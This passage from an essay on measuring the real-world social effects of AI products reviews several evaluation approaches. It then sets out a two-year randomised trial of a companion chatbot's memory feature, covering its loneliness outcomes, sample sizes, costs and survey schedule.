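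Regular surveys like the Global Pulse are the right source for a baseline because nobody has to organise them at short notice. But this one started after chatbots had become common, so it can provide a baseline only for later products. It also mostly records what people believe about AI. When people are asked whether they know someone who lost a job to automation, their answers reflect news coverage and guesswork as well as job losses. The survey would be more useful if the same people also reported on their own sleep, friendships and work.

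Carnegie's researchers reviewed 86 papers on generative AI's harms to public information and found that only nine claimed to measure an impact, all in one-off laboratory experiments. Lai and colleagues recommend starting with self-contained institutions, such as hospitals and courts, that keep records and can note whenever someone uses AI. A court could ask every party whether they had used it and compare outcomes with those of earlier cases. This would work well for errors in diagnosis or sentencing, but would do little to measure harms such as loneliness, which aren't confined to any institution. Comparing outcomes before and after also has the same problems as a national trend, unless some hospitals or courts start using AI later than others.

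In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) propose a standing forum called FRAME, in which large online panels would use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks and describe what they did with them. They compare today's tests of AI models to clinical trials and say that there is no equivalent of epidemiology to follow products in everyday use. The comparison is apt, but paid panellists doing set tasks are still closer to a clinical trial than to epidemiology.

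Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, suggest a different approach that uses no personal data or company logs. They would watch for patterns in what AI systems produce, such as sudden jumps in volume or the same phrasing turning up in unrelated places. This could have detected that petitions on Change.org were growing more similar. It couldn't show whether anyone was lonelier, because it deliberately never connects an output with a person. So far, Skumanich and Kim have described a framework but reported no results.

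### A plan for memory in a companion chatbot

Suppose a company with several million adult users plans to let its companion chatbot remember earlier conversations. Memory might reduce loneliness by making the chatbot a better companion, or it might draw people away from their friends. The quantity to estimate is the effect on adult users, over two years, of having memory available in this app, compared with having the same app without it.

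The two main outcomes are loneliness and hours spent with other people in person. The smallest effect of interest is 0.05 SD. With a baseline correlation of 0.6, detecting it takes 4,020 people per group if everyone sticks to their assigned group. If 80% of people who are offered memory leave it on, and 10% of the others get it from a rival app, use differs between the groups by only 70 percentage points, and the number needed rises to about 8,200 per group. If 78% are still answering after two years, the company has to recruit about 10,500 people per group, or 21,000 altogether. Paying each of them $20 for each of seven surveys would cost up to $2.9 million.

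Half of the participants should be people who have just signed up, since the effects on them may differ from those on established users. All participants should agree beforehand to take part in a study in which features differ.

Releasing memory region by region would add little. If 3% of adults use the app, a harm of 0.05 SD to each user changes a region's average by 0.0015 SD, and detecting that would take about seven million people in each group. The spillover is more likely to affect a few people close to the user, so each participant names one friend, partner or relative before the draw, and researchers survey that person too. If half of those contacts take part and they stay in the study at the same rate as participants, about 4,100 per group will remain after two years, enough to detect an effect on them of 0.05 SD.

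| When | What to record | In whom |
|---|---|---|
| Six months before release | Publish the outcomes, method and smallest effect of interest; appoint an independent board | – |
| Two months before | Loneliness, time with others, sleep, mood, use of every AI product; consent to link health records; name a close contact | 21,000 users |
| One month before | The same questions about loneliness and time with others | The named contacts |
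| One week before | Draw lots and lodge the list with a statistics office | All participants |
| From release onwards | Log of model version, memory setting and other features | All participants |
| Every month | Two questions on loneliness, by text message | All participants |
| Months 1, 3, 6, 12 and 24 | Full survey, including rival apps with memory | Users; contacts at months 6, 12 and 24 |
| Months 6 and 12 | Check for harm above 0.10 SD, and stop if it is clear | The independent board |
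| Month 27 | Full survey, three months after everyone can have memory | Users |

The monthly text messages are meant to catch harms that fade between the longer surveys. The yearly surveys in Manchester could have missed such harms. If the two groups are equally lonely after two years, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on people who use memory would run from about −0.035 to +0.035 SD, which would rule out the 0.05 SD effect that the researchers had said would matter.

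At month 24 the company offers memory to the group that went without it. It doesn't take memory away from the others, because that would measure the effect of losing it, and thousands of Reddit users grieved when companies changed or retired their AI companions.
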